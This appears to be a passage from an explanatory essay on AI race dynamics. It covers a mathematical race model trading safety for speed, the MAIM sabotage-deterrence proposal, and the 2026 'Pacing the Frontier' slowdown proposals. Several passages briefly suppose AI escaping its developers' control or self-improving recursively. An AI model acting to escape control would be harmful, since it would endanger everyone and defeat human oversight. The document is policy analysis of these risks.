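In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected that a group planning a pivotal act would alarm everyone else and damage its own culture. He thought many institutions could instead make the world safe by working together. Hanson had warned in 2008 that people who expect a total war help bring it about. By 2025, Yudkowsky was calling for an international treaty to stop everyone from building superintelligence, including the groups he might once have hoped would build it first.

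In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favored a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. Even a temporary lead could give the coalition military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until its remaining adversaries were better off accepting the same deal. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period after the Soviet Union collapsed, when democracies had no strong rival.

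The physicist Max Tegmark called this strategy a delusion, because the coalition would be racing to build machines that nobody knows how to control. Amodei believes that careful developers can build them safely. Even if he is right, the Chinese government would almost certainly see a permanent 1991 as its own lasting defeat, which would give it a strong reason to race too.

### Trading safety for speed

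Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

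In one example, two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both are completely careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected value of 0.5. If one reduces its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value to about 0.54. The other team then does the same, which makes their chances of winning equal again but creates a 10% risk of disaster and lowers each team's expected value to 0.45.

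They both have a reason to keep cutting until their safety falls to

s = µ / (en)

which is 0.5 in this case. At that point each team expects only 0.25, half of what it would have had if both had stayed careful, and neither can do better by changing its own level of safety. The risk of disaster is 50%.

These are the model's results for µ = 1 with different numbers of teams, levels of enmity and amounts of information:

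| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger, but it can lower it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

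The surprising result is that the teams are safest when they know nothing about how capable anyone is. If everyone knows everything, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them. To win, the second team must make its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. This isn't worth its while as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

s = Δ / e

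With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can therefore maintain a safety level of only 0.2. It would have to be 1 ahead to be completely careful, or 0.5 ahead if enmity were 0.5.

This supports Drexler's view that a leader needs a comfortable lead to be cautious, but it also suggests that making losing less terrible would encourage caution too. Amodei's coalition would lengthen the lead but might also make its rivals more afraid of losing. A believable promise to share the benefits would help more if it reduced enmity.

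In the model, a false belief can also create a dangerous race. Teams decide how much safety to give up based on how bad they expect losing to be, so if they wrongly think the winner will rule the world, they will cut safety just as much as if they were right.

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or capability on these scales. The model also assumes that each team acts alone. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree to be more careful. But to reach an agreement, each team has to know something about what the others are doing, and in this model that knowledge often makes a race more dangerous. They concede that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

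### Sabotage as a deterrent

A country that expects to lose the race can try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that states will do this. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, it may succeed, or it may lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. To prevent either outcome, its rivals might spy on the project, then hack its computers or recruit insiders to sabotage it, and finally bomb its data centres.

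Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence in which a state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They oppose a secret American crash programme because China would probably discover and attack it. To keep a conflict from spreading, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate. They also want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to make more chips at home.

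Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, argued in 2025 that sabotage would probably not work as a deterrent. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but it is hard to say when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. In 1986, Drexler had made the same point about a ban. A rival might notice too late, or attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake. Sabotage may also only delay the leader. A leader that is nine months ahead and loses three months to an attack is still six months ahead, and now has a reason to retaliate.

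Supporters can answer that deterrence doesn't have to be certain. A government may decide against a $100 billion project if it sees even a fair chance of losing it. Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites, as the study of Huawei's Horinger site showed. But satellite images show only how much computing power a country has, not what its best model can do. Copies of a model can also survive the destruction of a data centre.

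Sabotage makes most sense if the leader really is about to gain a decisive advantage. Governments could misjudge whether it is, and either start a war over a lead that would soon have disappeared or do nothing until it was too late to stop the leader.

Drexler now favours a different kind of pressure. *Coercive Cooperation* discusses a state that wants both sides to be able to defend themselves, while its rival still wants to dominate. The first state uses diplomacy and the rival's own fear of an uncontrolled arms race to push the rival towards an arrangement that benefits both.

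### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down together if necessary. They did not say that anyone should slow down yet.

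John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Someone willing to slow down if others did may keep racing only because nobody else has admitted to feeling the same way.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed a law with five main parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next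 one.

He still wants democracies to be ahead. He rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he would keep the limits on selling chips to China. He also admits a problem with Anthropic's strategy, which is to set an example that other companies feel they have to follow. He writes that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

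Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the commercial race is dangerous but objected to Amodei setting the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and Karpf doubted that the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown could help a leader keep its place, but the law Amodei proposed in November would also restrict Anthropic. Karpf noted that two of Anthropic's competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, had responded favourably to the September plan.

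Support from a few chief executives may not be enough. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) warned that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the proposals. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggested that prospects might improve in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House could still resist.

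The most common strategic objection to an AI slowdown is that China would gain. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. China does not seem to think the plan benefits it, and called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

The objection is serious, because estimates of the American lead in models range from about three to nine months. Unless China also slowed down, a single 90-day wait could use up all of a three-month lead or a third of a nine-month one, and each much stronger model would require another wait. But the effect also depends on how much Chinese laboratories rely on copying. Suppose an American company takes four months to build each new generation of models and then waits three. A Chinese laboratory that can only copy would have to wait too, and would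 stay the same number of months behind. To overtake the American company, it would have to build each new generation by itself in less than seven months.

Limits on chip sales are meant to make that harder, so they fit well with a slowdown. They also make China less likely to agree to one, since the United States would be asking for its cooperation while trying to hold it back. Amodei praised the White House for taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it would not slow AI development in either country.
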